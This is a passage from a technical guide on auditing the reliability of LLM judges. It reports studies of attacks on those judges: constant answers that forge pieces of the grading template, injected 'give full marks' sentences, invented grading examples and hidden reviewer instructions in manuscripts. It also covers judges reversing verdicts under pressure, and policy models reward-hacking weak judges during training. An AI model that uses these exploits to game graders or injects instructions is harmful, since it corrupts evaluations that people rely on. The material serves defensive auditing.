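| MT-Bench | Gemma 3 4B | 50–51% | 0.1–0.5% | 2.4–2.8% | 47–53% |
| Search Arena | GPT-5.6 Luna | 58–62% | 5.2–5.3% | 10.5% | – |
| Search Arena | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 64–66% | 1.6–2.6% | 8.1–8.6% | – |
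| Search Arena | Gemma 3 4B | 53% | 0.3–0.4% | 13.8–16.0% | – |
| GSM8K | GPT-5.6 Luna | 96–97% | 0.1% | 0.7% | 41–55% |
| GSM8K | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 98% | 0.3% | 0.3–0.6% | 49–68% |
| GSM8K | Gemma 3 4B | 90–91% | 0.4–0.7% | 3.6–3.9% | 9–10% |

On MT-Bench, the small model Gemma 3 4B was the most stable judge, but it was also the least accurate and the worst at detecting degraded answers. On GSM8K, it was right about 90% of the time but detected only about one in ten degraded solutions. A judge that approves nearly everything can produce both GSM8K results if most of the original solutions are correct.

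The Search Arena results show that repeating calls can't replace invariant probes. Gemma 3 4B almost always gave the same verdict on an identical prompt, but harmless edits changed 14–16% of its verdicts. A developer who had only repeated the calls would have judged it the most reliable of the three. Search Arena has no directional results because making the better answer worse, for example by removing a fact, need not reverse the preference if that answer was much better to begin with.

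In one audit, DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored 250 MT-Bench items. Reordering the rubric's criteria changed 15.9% of the scores by more than one point, compared with a baseline of 4.0% when the grading was repeated without reordering. With 250 items, a gap this large is very unlikely to be chance. One item fell from an average of 9.5 to 2.0. However, the audit used the same new order for every item, so the 15.9% applies only to that order, and another might change fewer scores.

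The same audit counted any drop in score as a sign that the judge had detected a degraded answer. This can overstate how often a noisy judge detects degradation, because its scores sometimes fall by chance. Directional probes therefore need a baseline, which is how often an unchanged answer scores lower on a second call. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's result on one probe needed no such correction, because its score never fell when the probe broke a formatting requirement that the answer had met.

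Detection rates also depend on which model writes the probes. When a different model wrote the same types of probes, the share of degraded answers noticed changed by 7.5 percentage points on average, while the flip rate on harmless edits changed by only 0.5 points. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash on GSM8K, detection rose from 49% to 68%. There are many ways to make an answer worse, and some are easier to spot than others. Developers should therefore compare judges on the same probes and not treat a detection rate as a fixed property of the judge.

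### RAND's Judge Reliability Harness

RAND, a research institute, has published a free tool for the same purpose. Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) used it in *Judge Reliability Harness* to test four judges on four benchmarks. Persuade contains school essays scored from 1 to 6. HarmBench and FORTRESS contain replies to dangerous requests, and AgentHarm contains records of AI agents carrying out harmful tasks.

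The harness makes three purely visual changes to an answer: blank lines between paragraphs, extra spaces within lines, and indentation. It also paraphrases answers and makes them longer or shorter without changing their content. Its main directional probe, the label flip, rewrites an answer so that it should receive the opposite verdict. For essays, the harness instead writes new samples aimed at each score level. For agents, it edits the record so that the agent either breaks a rule in the rubric or satisfies the rubric. It also submits unchanged copies to measure the baseline.

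The table shows how often each judge gave the expected grade, averaged over the tests for each benchmark.

| Judge | Persuade | HarmBench | FORTRESS | AgentHarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Opus 4.5 on AgentHarm) | 37% | 61% | 69% | 81% |
| GPT-4o | 48% | 62% | 70% | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53% | 62% | 63% | 81% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 53% | 74% | 79% | 91% |

No judge was reliable everywhere. The cheapest, Llama 4 Maverick, did at least as well as the others on three benchmarks and nearly as well as the best on Persuade. But most tests used only ten items, so a single item could change a judge's score on a test by ten points.

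The scores also don't separate instability from error, because the harness compares each grade with the expected one rather than with the judge's earlier grade of the same answer. On Persuade, the judges gave the expected score to only 37.5% of unchanged essays, compared with 60% of paraphrased ones. The low figures for that benchmark therefore reflect the difficulty of matching an exact score on a six-point scale more than the effect of the edits.

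Dev and colleagues conclude that layout changes harm judges' performance more than paraphrasing does, except on FORTRESS. Comparison with the unchanged answers supports this only on HarmBench, where judges matched the expected verdict on 68% of unchanged answers, 72% of paraphrases and 50–62% of answers with altered layout. On FORTRESS, paraphrasing did more harm: judges matched the expected verdict on 83% of unchanged answers, 58% of paraphrases and 73–83% of answers with altered layout. On Persuade, they matched it on 35–53% of essays with altered layout, about the same as for unchanged essays.

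The label flips are more worrying. The judges gave the correct verdict on only half of the rewritten answers in FORTRESS and 63% of those in HarmBench. In AgentHarm, Claude Opus 4.5 recognised 11 of the 16 records that contained an inserted violation, and the other three judges recognised 14.

### Damage that judges overlook

Judges penalize some kinds of damage much more than others. *RubricRobustness* (Sharma, Kenstler and Liu) altered growing shares of the sentences in answers from HealthBench and WildBench. Reversing the meaning of sentences lowered scores sharply, with slopes of about −0.38 on HealthBench and −0.55 on WildBench. Irrelevant additions had much less effect, and often more than 35% of the sentences had to change before the score dropped by a quarter. The rubrics may be at fault rather than the judge, since a judge that applies its criteria faithfully would not deduct points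 for irrelevant material unless a criterion mentions it.

Missing information is also hard for a judge to detect. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) tested eight judge designs on medical notes and damaged copies of them. On a measure where 0.5 is chance, the judges scored 0.79–0.94 when the damaged copy contained an added or altered fact, but only 0.50–0.63 when it was missing a fact. To detect an omission, a judge has to infer what the note should have contained. An audit whose directional probes only insert errors would therefore make the judge look more reliable than it is.

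A developer can also reverse a criterion and keep the answer the same, which should reverse the verdict. For example, an answer that meets "states the dose" fails "does not state the dose". Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, tried this on HealthBench with a small model from 2024, Qwen2.5-7B, as the judge. The verdict reversed in only 17% of cases for answers by one model and 32% for answers by another. When they kept the criterion and compared an answer written to satisfy it with one written to violate it, the verdict changed in 38% of 493 pairs. A stronger judge would probably do better. Another small model wrote the altered material, so some of these failures may come from faults in that material.

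### Checking the probes

Faulty probes make a judge look worse than it is. If one in ten "deleted fact" probes leaves the fact in place, even a perfect judge will seem to miss 10% of deletions. Some probes, such as swapping two answers, are correct by construction. For the rest, both tools have a language model other than the judge check the altered items. RAND's researchers also reviewed these items by hand. They accepted the probes for three benchmarks unchanged but corrected 14 of the 16 AgentHarm records that were supposed to contain violations, largely because the safety training of the model writing them interfered.

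It can also be unclear whether an edit should affect the grade. In the audit of DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the planning model left out edits that changed the answer's length because the rubric rewarded depth, so a longer answer might deserve a higher score. With such a rubric, a developer can still test for a preference for length by adding text that only repeats earlier points.

Paraphrasing an essay can also change the grade it deserves. A language model that rewords a twelve-year-old's essay may well improve the prose, and a judge of writing quality would then be right to raise the mark. MAWILE counts changing how confident an answer sounds as a harmless edit, but a medical rubric may reward appropriate doubt.

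Deletions can be ambiguous too. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026), judges passed 78–99% of worked solutions after researchers deleted a required step. The paper partly defends these verdicts, because the judges had to decide whether the answer followed, and a reader can often infer the missing step. In the study of medical notes, judges did little better than chance when a deleted fact was restated elsewhere in the note. If the restatement contains everything that mattered, the judge has little reason to lower the score.

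Developers can settle many of these cases by having people grade a sample of the original and altered answers without knowing which is which. If the human grades also change, the edit isn't a valid test of stability for that rubric. If the graders disagree about whether the edit matters, the rubric probably needs a rule for it.

### What averaging cures

Suppose a judge's score has a constant bias b and random noise with standard deviation σ. Averaging n independent calls gives a root-mean-square error of √(b² + σ²/n). With a bias of 5 points and noise of 4, the error is 6.4 points for one call and 5.2 for the average of ten, and more calls cannot bring it below 5.

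Taking a majority vote over repeated calls can make verdicts worse. If a judge wrongly passes an answer on 70% of calls, the majority of 11 independent calls will wrongly pass it 92% of the time.

Some biases do average out if the developer varies their cause. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) studied rubrics that describe each score from 1 to 5. They rotated the list of scores so that each appeared equally often in every position, which means an unbiased judge would choose each position 20% of the time. When grading news summaries, GPT-OSS-20B chose the first position 28% of the time and Gemma 3 27B chose the last 31% of the time. Moving a criterion within the list of criteria also changed its average score, by 0.8 points on the five-point scale in the most extreme case. Telling the judge to ignore the order of the options made almost no difference.

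For the judges with strong position bias, averaging ten calls with different orders brought the scores closer to human ratings. Repeating one fixed order ten times achieved only 8% of that gain, because the ten calls were almost identical at a temperature of zero. Three different orders achieved about two-thirds of the gain.

Averaging over different orders also changed which of four answers ranked first on 15–41% of prompts, compared with the fixed order. Some of these changes may only have broken ties, because a fixed order tends to give whole-number scores. But anyone who uses a judge to pick the best of several answers should vary the order.

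To reduce day-to-day variation in its results, Scale AI averages three judges whose prompts say the same thing in slightly different words. This cut the variance by at least half. Averaging three independent calls would cut it by two-thirds even if the prompts were identical, so the reduction doesn't show that the different wording helped.

There are still good reasons to vary the prompt. *JudgeSense* (2026) tested 25 judges and found that rewording the instructions nearly always reduced agreement more than sending the same prompt again. In Yagubyan's study, an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict in a quarter of the cases tested. A panel with varied prompts averages over such effects instead of depending on one arbitrary wording.

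Averaging the grades of several judges does not remove a bias they all share. If all three grade long answers too highly, their average will also be too high. Using different models may help, but only if they make different mistakes. On AgentHarm, the best panel of three models was no more accurate than the best single judge.

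## Testing the judge with answers that deserve no credit

A no-credit probe is an answer built to deserve no marks, such as a blank reply to a maths problem. The developer submits many of them to the judge and calculates the false-credit rate, which is the share it passes. The test needs no human graders, because the developer knows the right grade in advance.

With a rubric, the right score for a probe may be above zero, because avoidance credit gives points even to an empty answer. The developer should therefore count as false credit only the part of each probe's score that exceeds the formula's score for an empty answer.

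A judge that rejects everything has a false-credit rate of zero, so the audit also needs correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on automatic graders, reports that the model AceMath-7B-RM passed only 2.0% of deliberately corrupted solutions but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Ordinary wrong answers are also a useful comparison. If a judge passes a third of them and a third of the no-credit probes, it is lenient in general, and the probes have not exposed a special weakness.

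The probes fall into five classes:

| Class | What the candidate submits | How the judge can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Empty or constant answers | A blank, a punctuation mark, or the same text for every question | It supplies the missing answer itself |
| Generic openings | A phrase announcing a solution that never comes | It treats the start of an answer as an answer |
| Self-praise | A claim that the answer is correct or meets every criterion | It repeats the claim as its verdict |
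| Text addressed to the judge | An instruction about the grade, or a forged piece of the grading prompt | It follows the candidate's text instead of the developer's |
| Pressure after the verdict | A complaint that the grade was wrong | It gives way without new evidence |

Whether a test answer deserves no credit depends on the question. For example, "true" deserves none when the correct answer is a whole number, but it may be correct in a true-or-false quiz.

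### A constant answer that beat every verified model

In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) ran several popular benchmarks on a "null model", a program that returns the same text whatever the question. One of them, AlpacaEval 2.0, has 805 questions. Its judge, a version of GPT-4, compared each answer with a reference model's and picked the better one. The benchmark then adjusted the win rate for length, because LLM judges tend to prefer long answers.

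The researchers began with constant answers that praised themselves or told the judge how to vote. These won less than 1% of comparisons. The researchers then imitated the layout of the judge's prompt, which marked off the two answers with labels and quotation marks. The constant answer contained copies of these marks, so the real comparison seemed to end early and a second one, with two empty answers, seemed to begin. GPT-4 tended to choose the first of two equal answers, and the researchers arranged the forged labels so that this choice counted as a win for the null model. The null model won 76.8% of the time with this answer.

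An automated search then found a prefix of apparently meaningless characters that raised the win rate to 86.5%, compared with 57.5% for the best verified result from a real model. The search used only ten questions, all from a different public dataset, so someone could cheat this way without seeing the test. The length adjustment also helped the null model, raising its layout-copying answer from a raw win rate of 59.5% to 76.8% because the text was short.

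An audit that used only the mild probes would have found a false-credit rate below 1% and passed this judge. Testing one published attack text would not have been enough either. When Zheng and colleagues used two Llama 3 models as judges, the layout-copying answer won less than 3% of comparisons, but after they searched for text that worked against each judge, the null model won about 95%. These judges are old and the percentages don't apply to current ones, but an auditor still has to try several classes of probe, including forged pieces of the judge's actual template.

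### One token to fool a judge

The null model needed an elaborate text, but Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that some judges give credit for a single punctuation mark. They noticed this when a training run collapsed. The model being trained had stopped solving problems and was writing only short opening phrases, which its judge, Qwen2.5-72B, kept marking as correct.

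The researchers then tested a range of judges on five sets of questions, from school arithmetic to general knowledge. Each judge received the question, the correct answer and the candidate's response, and classified the response as matching the correct answer or not. The ten probes were a blank space, three punctuation marks and six generic openings in several languages. The table shows each judge's average false-credit rate and its highest rate for any one probe on any one set. The last column gives agreement with human graders on 500 ordinary answers, for the judges on which the researchers measured it.

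| Judge | Average false credit | Worst case | Kappa with humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 80.6% | 95.1% | 0.81 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 66.8% | 90.9% | 0.88 |
| GPT-4o | 14.6% | 53.6% | 0.90 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.6% | 31.0% | 0.80 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 12.4% | 57.7% | – |
| o1 | 6.0% | 37.3% | – |
| Multi-sub RM | 1.1% | 11.5% | 0.91 |
| Master-RM-7B | 0.1% | 2.9% | 0.90 |

A judge's agreement with people on ordinary answers was almost no help in predicting whether it would pass worthless ones. Qwen2.5-72B agreed with people nearly as well as GPT-4o did (a kappa of 0.88 against 0.90), yet it passed two-thirds of the worthless answers.

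The rates also varied by subject. Claude 4 Sonnet accepted 0.7% of the probes on general-subject questions and 28.2% on problems from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard school competition. GPT-4o accepted 21.5% on school arithmetic but 3.6% on the AIME. A developer therefore has to run the probes on the questions the judge will grade and can't rely on a published rate.

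### Why a judge passes an empty answer

One explanation is that the judge answers the question itself and then grades its own answer. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey of attacks, attributes one such weakness to this tendency and reports that it is stronger in larger models. When Zhao and colleagues removed the question from the prompt and left only the response and the correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B's false-credit rate fell from 87.6% to zero on school arithmetic and from 78.7% to 2.8% on a harder set of maths problems, which fits this explanation. But the rate fell only from 62.3% to 50.1% on open-ended reasoning questions, so the explanation is at best partial.

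Model size alone does not predict how often a judge gives false credit. Among Qwen2.5 models, the smallest had the lowest false-credit rate, but it barely agreed with human graders (kappa of 0.10), so its low rate is not evidence of good grading. The rate was high for the next two sizes, low for models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, and high again for the largest.

Asking a judge to reason before its verdict often makes it more accurate on ordinary answers, but it can also make the judge give false credit more often. Zhao and colleagues combined written reasoning with a majority vote over five replies. This lowered Qwen2.5-72B's average rate of false credit from 66.8% to 50.9% but raised Qwen2.5-7B's from 12.6% to 40.4%. On school arithmetic, the smaller model's rate rose from 12.8% to 87.6%. These increases may occur because a judge that reasons can work out the missing solution itself.

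### Training a judge to reject empty answers

To fix the flaw, the researchers started from 160,000 graded answers that another team had used to train a judge. They took 20,000 of the questions, had GPT-4o mini write a solution to each, and kept only the first sentence of each solution, which usually restates the task without solving any of it. They labelled all 20,000 sentences as wrong, added them to the original data, and trained two Qwen2.5 models on the combined data. None of the ten test probes appeared in the added data.

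The smaller of the two new judges, Master-RM-7B, accepted 0.1% of the probes. Most of the improvement came from ordinary training in grading. Multi-sub RM, the same base model trained on the original 160,000 answers without the additions, accepted 1.1%, compared with 12.6% for the base model before any training in grading. The extra examples mattered more in the worst case, where the acceptance rate fell from 11.5% to 2.9%. Agreement with people stayed about the same, so the new judge had not simply become stricter with all answers.

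### Newer judges

Recent models accept these particular probes much less often. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested models with 14 kinds of worthless answer to 471 maths problems. Qwen3.6-35B, released in 2026, accepted essentially only one kind, a lone bracket. The later Qwen3.8-27B accepted a generic opening on 1.5% of the problems, a one-word answer on 0.4%, and none of the others. All 14 kinds had been published before these tests, so developers may have trained their models to reject them, and the low rates may not extend to new kinds.

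The same study shows how much the rest of the judge configuration matters. With Lyu and colleagues' prompt, the older Qwen2.5-7B accepted one generic opening on 86% of problems. In Zhao and colleagues' tests, the model accepted the same opening on 24% of a different set of maths problems. The change of problems may explain part of the difference, but the effect of written reasoning on this model suggests that the prompt explains much of it.

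Worthless answers that look like work are harder to reject than blanks. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a rubric judge for questions about images. On ordinary answers, 95.0% of its verdicts matched those of a group of stronger models. The researchers then built 1,000 bad answers, 250 of each kind:

| Kind of answer | False-credit rate |
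|---|---|
| Irrelevant | 1.5% |
| Wrong but plausible | 5.6% |
| Working that never states a final answer | 11.5% |
| Written to exploit this judge | 18.0% |

The unfinished answers often mentioned the correct value in the working without choosing it. An auditor who tested the judge only with irrelevant text would have put the rate at 1.5% and missed most of the problem.

### Worthless answers in student marking

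*Rubric-Conditioned LLM Grading* (Deng, Farber and colleagues, 2026) tested how a judge handles both honest confusion and attempts to cheat, using SciEntsBank, a collection of short answers to science questions. The judge was again Qwen2.5-72B, which saw the question, a reference answer and the grading guidelines.

The judge did best with the simplest scale, correct or incorrect, where it matched the human label 76% of the time, with a kappa of 0.51. With five categories, including "partially correct", "contradictory" and "irrelevant", accuracy fell to 57% and kappa to 0.34. The judge was more lenient than the human graders and often gave partial credit to irrelevant answers. These were real student answers, so a judge can give undeserved credit even when nobody is trying to deceive it.

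Deng and colleagues then had the judge grade each answer ten times and passed the answer to a person when too few of the grades agreed. As they raised the required share from 55% to 95%, accuracy on the two-way scale rose from 77.4% to 81.1%, and the share of answers graded automatically fell from 98.2% to 85.6%. On the five-way scale, accuracy rose from 59.3% to 64.1%, but the share graded automatically fell to 54%. The method does find doubtful grades, since the judge had correctly graded only about half of the answers that were sent to people after the threshold rose. But at 95%, almost a fifth of the remaining two-way grades were wrong.

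To attack the judge, the researchers replaced the students' answers with fixed texts. Some were empty phrases, some were claims that the answer was correct or instructions to the judge to say so, and some imitated the grading format. The judge rejected more than 90% of the texts in every group. In some of the failures, it used the reference answer to construct a justification for a one-word answer. In others, it treated a claim that the answer was good as the student's own comment and gave partial credit.

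The same model had accepted two-thirds of Zhao and colleagues' probes. The studies used different questions and texts, so the reason for the gap is uncertain. It may be that Deng and colleagues' scale included suitable labels for a worthless answer, such as "irrelevant", while the earlier prompt allowed only yes or no.

### Text addressed to the judge

A student who wants to cheat is unlikely to throw away a real answer, because it is easier to add an instruction to it. This is called prompt injection, and it works when the judge treats text in the material it is grading as part of its own instructions. Karjus, Allkivi and colleagues (2026), in *Machine-Assisted Grading of Nationwide School-Leaving Essay Exams with LLMs and Statistical NLP*, tested it on 100 Estonian school essays by adding one sentence that told the judge, GPT-4.1, to give full marks. The average score rose by 6.43 points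 out of 27. Every essay gained at least 2 points, and one gained 16. GPT-4.1 graded each of the nine criteria in a separate call, but this gave no protection because every call included the added sentence. The prompt contained no defence against injection, so these results are for an unprotected judge.

Li, Filippov and colleagues (2026), in *Important You should give me full credits!*, ran a larger test with 30 questions, 100 real student answers to each, and five judges. They assumed a student would not know the questions in advance and so would have to use the same text for every question. They compared three kinds of text: instructions written by hand, instructions refined by another model using the scores as feedback, and a long list of invented grading examples that all gave full marks.

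On average, 56.9% of the attacked answers scored higher than before. The invented examples worked best. Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised its score for fewer than 10% of answers with either kind of instruction, but for up to 72% with the invented examples. Many real grading prompts include marked sample answers, and the judge apparently treated the invented ones the same way. An audit that tested only direct commands would have rated Claude as nearly immune.

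The refined instructions did worse than the handwritten ones because the attacking model saw only a score, which gave it little information about why an attempt had failed. Showing candidates the judge's explanations could therefore help an attacker as well as an honest student.

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia reported finding hidden instructions to AI reviewers in 17 research manuscripts from authors at 14 institutions. The instructions, in white text or tiny type, asked for favourable reviews. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who used AI against the rules. The discovery did not establish whether any instruction had changed a review, but it showed that a judge may read text in a file that a human reader cannot see. Probes for a judge that grades uploaded documents should therefore go through the same file conversion as real submissions.

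Injected text can also hide an answer's faults. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* describes an attack that inserts emojis into harmful replies. The emojis break words into unfamiliar fragments, so a judge that checks for harmful content may miss it. If the rubric penalizes faults, the audit should include answers with disguised faults.

### Pressure to change a verdict

Some systems let the candidate respond to a grade. Dutta and Moharir (2026), in *Stability vs. Manipulability*, tested what happens when someone disputes the verdict. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini each judged which answer was better in 100 pairs. On a second call with the same prompt, they changed 2 of 200 verdicts. When the researchers neutrally asked them to reconsider, the models changed none.

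The researchers then argued for whichever answer the judge had rejected. They expressed doubt, claimed that experts disagreed, or offered reasons. The judges reversed 49% of their verdicts. When the challenge appealed to experts, they reversed 74%, and their agreement with human preferences fell from 67% to 48%.

When challenged, the judges reversed 45% of the verdicts that matched human preferences and 54% of those that did not. Because most of the original verdicts were right, 64% of the reversals made the result worse. The judges always rated their confidence at 70 or more out of 100, so these ratings did not help identify which verdicts a challenge would reverse.

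In a second test, the challenger argued for an answer picked without regard to the judge's verdict, so many challenges supported that verdict. The judges changed 19.4% of their verdicts, but did not move towards the favoured answer overall. They chose it 49.4% of the time, compared with 51.3% after the neutral request, so they must have moved away from it about as often as towards it. The challenges therefore changed verdicts without giving the challenger reliable control over them. The 49% from the first test is better read as the result of a deliberate stress test than as a general rate.

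The study covered only two older models from one company, and the models compared answers instead of applying a rubric. Even so, the results are a reason not to let students argue with the judge that graded them, because a persistent student could end up with a higher mark than an equally deserving but quieter one.

Abolishing appeals would be worse, because first grades are often wrong. Karjus and colleagues report that in Estonia's national school-leaving exam, which people mark, 51% of 69 appeals in 2023 and 60% of 96 in 2024 raised the score. It is safer to have the student name the disputed criterion and the relevant passage, and let a person decide. If an LLM must regrade the work, it should use a new call containing neither the old verdict nor the student's complaint. This removes the pressure from the student, although the new grade will still vary by chance.

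### Defences

The easiest defence to add is telling the judge to treat everything in the answer as material to grade, never as an instruction. Li and colleagues tested several such warnings, which changed ordinary grades by less than 1% on average. They also tested PIGuard, a separate model that looks for injected text before the judge sees the answer. In their comparison, an answer that PIGuard flagged received the score it had before the attack. The table shows how often an attack still raised the score.

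| Judge | Written instruction: warning | Written instruction: PIGuard | Invented examples: warning | Invented examples: PIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 54% | 6% | 73% | 15% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56% | 22% | 56% | 23% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3% | 1% | 40% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23% | 4% | 84% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 95% | 7% | 73% | 18% |

PIGuard did much better than the warnings, but some of the remaining rises may not be due to the attacks. It missed only 6% of the written instructions, so missed instructions cannot explain all of the 22% for Gemini. Ordinary variation between two gradings may explain the rest, so this test also needs a baseline flip rate.

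A detector also flags some innocent students. PIGuard's published accuracy implies that it flags about 4 in 1,000 honest answers. If 1% of students cheat with written instructions, a year group of 1,000 would produce about nine correct flags and four false ones. A flag should therefore lead to human marking, not a penalty. Another detector in the study, OSS-Guard, caught 96% of the handwritten instructions but only 3% of the invented examples, so developers also need to test the detector with several classes of attack.

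The position of a warning may matter. In Qwen3-4B, a warning placed before the student's answer reduced the model's attention to the injected text by 54.5%, compared with about 30% for warnings placed after the answer. Attention measures how strongly a model draws on each part of its input and is only an indirect sign of how the grade will change.

Keeping the prompt secret gives little protection. Zheng and colleagues optimised their constant answer against reworded versions of the AlpacaEval template, and it still won 92.1% of comparisons under the real one, with Llama 3 8B as the judge. A filter for improbable text also failed, because it rated the layout-copying answer as no less probable than some normal answers. That answer worked by imitating the marks the template puts around each answer, so software should remove or escape such marks in submissions, though Zheng and colleagues did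 not test this.

Requiring the judge to reply in a strict format prevents parsing errors but not false credit. AlpacaEval's judge could reply only with one of two labels, and the null model still made it choose the wrong one. Strict checks on the candidate's answer are more useful. Lyu and colleagues wrote rules that flag a response as worthless if it contains neither a final answer nor any real mathematical work. The rules flagged all 6,123 responses in a collection of worthless answers and none of 12,500 genuine solutions. A developer could give flagged responses zero before they reach the judge. These rules suit mathematics better than essays, and a candidate can evade them by adding meaningless calculations.

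Developers can also withhold information that could lead the judge to fill gaps in an answer. In Yu and colleagues' system, the language model extracts the candidate's final value without seeing the correct one, and ordinary code compares the two. Giving the model the correct values and the image raised false credit for unfinished answers from 11.5% to 15.7%. Removing the code check raised it to 15.1%. These protections reduce false credit only modestly, but they hardly change accuracy on ordinary answers.

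Hardened judges have the strongest results, at least for questions with a reference answer. They include Master-RM and discriminative verifiers, which learn to classify an answer as right or wrong. *Checking the Checkers* reports that simple patterns fooled text-generating judges in up to 77.9% of cases, while discriminative verifiers remained robust. One such verifier, xVerify, accepted each of Lyu and colleagues' 14 patterns on at most 0.4% of problems. But both kinds of judge only check whether a response matches a known answer. A rubric judge for essays or medical advice has no single answer to match, so its developer would need to create worthless answers for each task and keep some out of the training data for testing.

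## Testing the judge against search and training

Worthless answers written by hand expose only the weaknesses an auditor has thought of. A search can expose others because it generates many answers and keeps those the judge scores highly, including ones that use tricks nobody anticipated. Training a model on the judge's scores goes further by making those tricks more common in the model's answers. An auditor can run both tests before any candidate optimizes against the judge.

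### What selection does to a score

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, write a judge's score as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

This bias, unlike noise, comes from a feature of the answer, such as its length or tone. The judge's overestimates and underestimates may cancel out across randomly chosen answers, but not across the highest-scoring ones, because an answer is more likely to reach the top if the judge has overrated it.

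Suppose that quality and the judge's total error are independent and normally distributed, each with a standard deviation of 1. Scores, which are the sum of the two, then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the best-scoring of 100 answers scores about 3.5 above average. Half of that lead is judge error, so the answer's quality is only about 1.8 above average. A perfect judge would pick an answer about 2.5 above average.

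In general, the share of the lead that reflects true quality equals r², where r is the correlation between score and true quality. Here r is 0.71, which would be respectable in an agreement study. If r were 0.5, close to the correlation between Sunkavalli's essay judges and human marks, three-quarters of the lead would be error.

Even so, more searching still helps in this model. The best-scoring of 10,000 answers is about 2.7 better than average, although its score is 5.4 above average. But more searching can make the answer worse when the judge makes a rare but large mistake. If one answer in 1,000 opens with a phrase that earns 10 undeserved points, the winner among 100 answers opens that way about 10% of the time, and its average quality is 1.6. The winner among 10,000 almost always opens that way. Only ten or so of those answers use the phrase, so the search is choosing among just those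 few, and the winner's quality drops to about 1.1 even though its score is much higher.

Research on training shows the same contrast between random and exploitable errors. *Checking the Checkers* concludes from 58 studies that random errors mostly slow learning, while the serious damage comes from errors that a model can learn to trigger. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of maths questions, and the trained model still reached 72.0% accuracy, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. In an experiment on arithmetic tasks, the checker wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", and accuracy fell from 85.6% to 0.6%. But tolerance of random errors varies, and one model collapsed when only 30% of the rewards were wrong.

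### A best-of-many test

The cheapest way to look for exploitable errors needs no training. For each of 50 tasks, say, the auditor has a model write 100 answers and has the judge score them all. The auditor keeps the judge's favourite for each task, along with one answer picked at random. A reference panel, made up of stronger judges from several model families, then grades both without seeing the first judge's scores. The result is the difference between two leads:

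gap = (judge's score for favourites − judge's score for random answers) − (panel's score for favourites − panel's score for random answers)

Without the random answers, a judge that scores every answer too high would look easy to game. In the example with normal distributions, an accurate panel would confirm 1.8 points of the 3.5-point lead, leaving a gap of about 1.8.

The judge should also regrade the answers it scored highest. If noise and bias each made up half the variance of its error, the lead of those answers would shrink from 3.5 to 2.7 in the second grading, and to 1.8 when the panel grades them. The first drop comes from noise and the second from bias.

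The auditor can use the same answers to test what happens as the search covers more candidates. The auditor takes the answer the judge scores highest from random subsets of 3, 10 and 30 answers, then from all 100, and has the panel grade each winner. If the judge's scores keep rising while the panel's level off or fall, the judge has a weakness that selecting by its scores can exploit. The whole test takes about 5,000 calls to the judge and a few hundred to each member of the panel.

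The auditor should also read the answers on which the judge and the panel differ most, to catch rare tricks. A trick phrase used in one answer in 1,000 would appear in about five of the 5,000 answers. It would barely change the average gap, but those five answers would probably have the largest gaps.

Picking the highest-scoring of 100 responses tests the judge only against what the model already writes occasionally, so a judge that passes may still fail when its scores are used as rewards in training.

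### Training against a weak judge and a strong one

Mahmoud and colleagues measured how much a model in training exploits its judge. They trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer medical and science questions, with rewards from either a weak judge, GPT-4o mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B, which costs substantially more to run. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 also graded the model's answers during training, but its grades did not affect the rewards.

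Every 25 training steps, the researchers saved a version of the model and had it answer the same 300 test questions in each subject. They then looked at the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and calculated how many of these credits the panel rejected:

exploitation rate = Σ w·N·J / Σ w·N

The sums run over every criterion of every test question, and w is the criterion's weight. N is 1 if the judge credits the criterion now but did not at the previous check, and 0 otherwise. J is 1 if all three panel judges reject the criterion, and 0 otherwise. If the judge newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and the panel unanimously rejects four of them, the rate is 40%.

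| Judge used in training | Subject | Agreement with panel before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Medicine | 82.9% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o mini | Science | 75.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 92.1% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 92.1% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, no panel member would have given about two-thirds of the credit the model was newly earning. The weak judge's scores rose sharply in both subjects, while the panel's soon levelled off. When the researchers repeated the medical run with versions of Qwen2.5 two and four times the size, the exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

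The rise in the rate is better evidence of gaming than its level. On a separate set of answers graded by human experts, GPT-OSS-120B matched the experts about as well as the panel members did, with a macro F1 of about 0.80. Some of its steady 15–28% rate may therefore be ordinary disagreement between equally good judges. Counting only unanimous rejections makes the rate conservative, but it does not remove mistakes that all three panel judges share.

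GPT-4o mini's macro F1 against the same experts was only a few points lower, at 0.76 in medicine and 0.75 in science. An auditor who saw only those figures would have had little reason to expect such different results in training.

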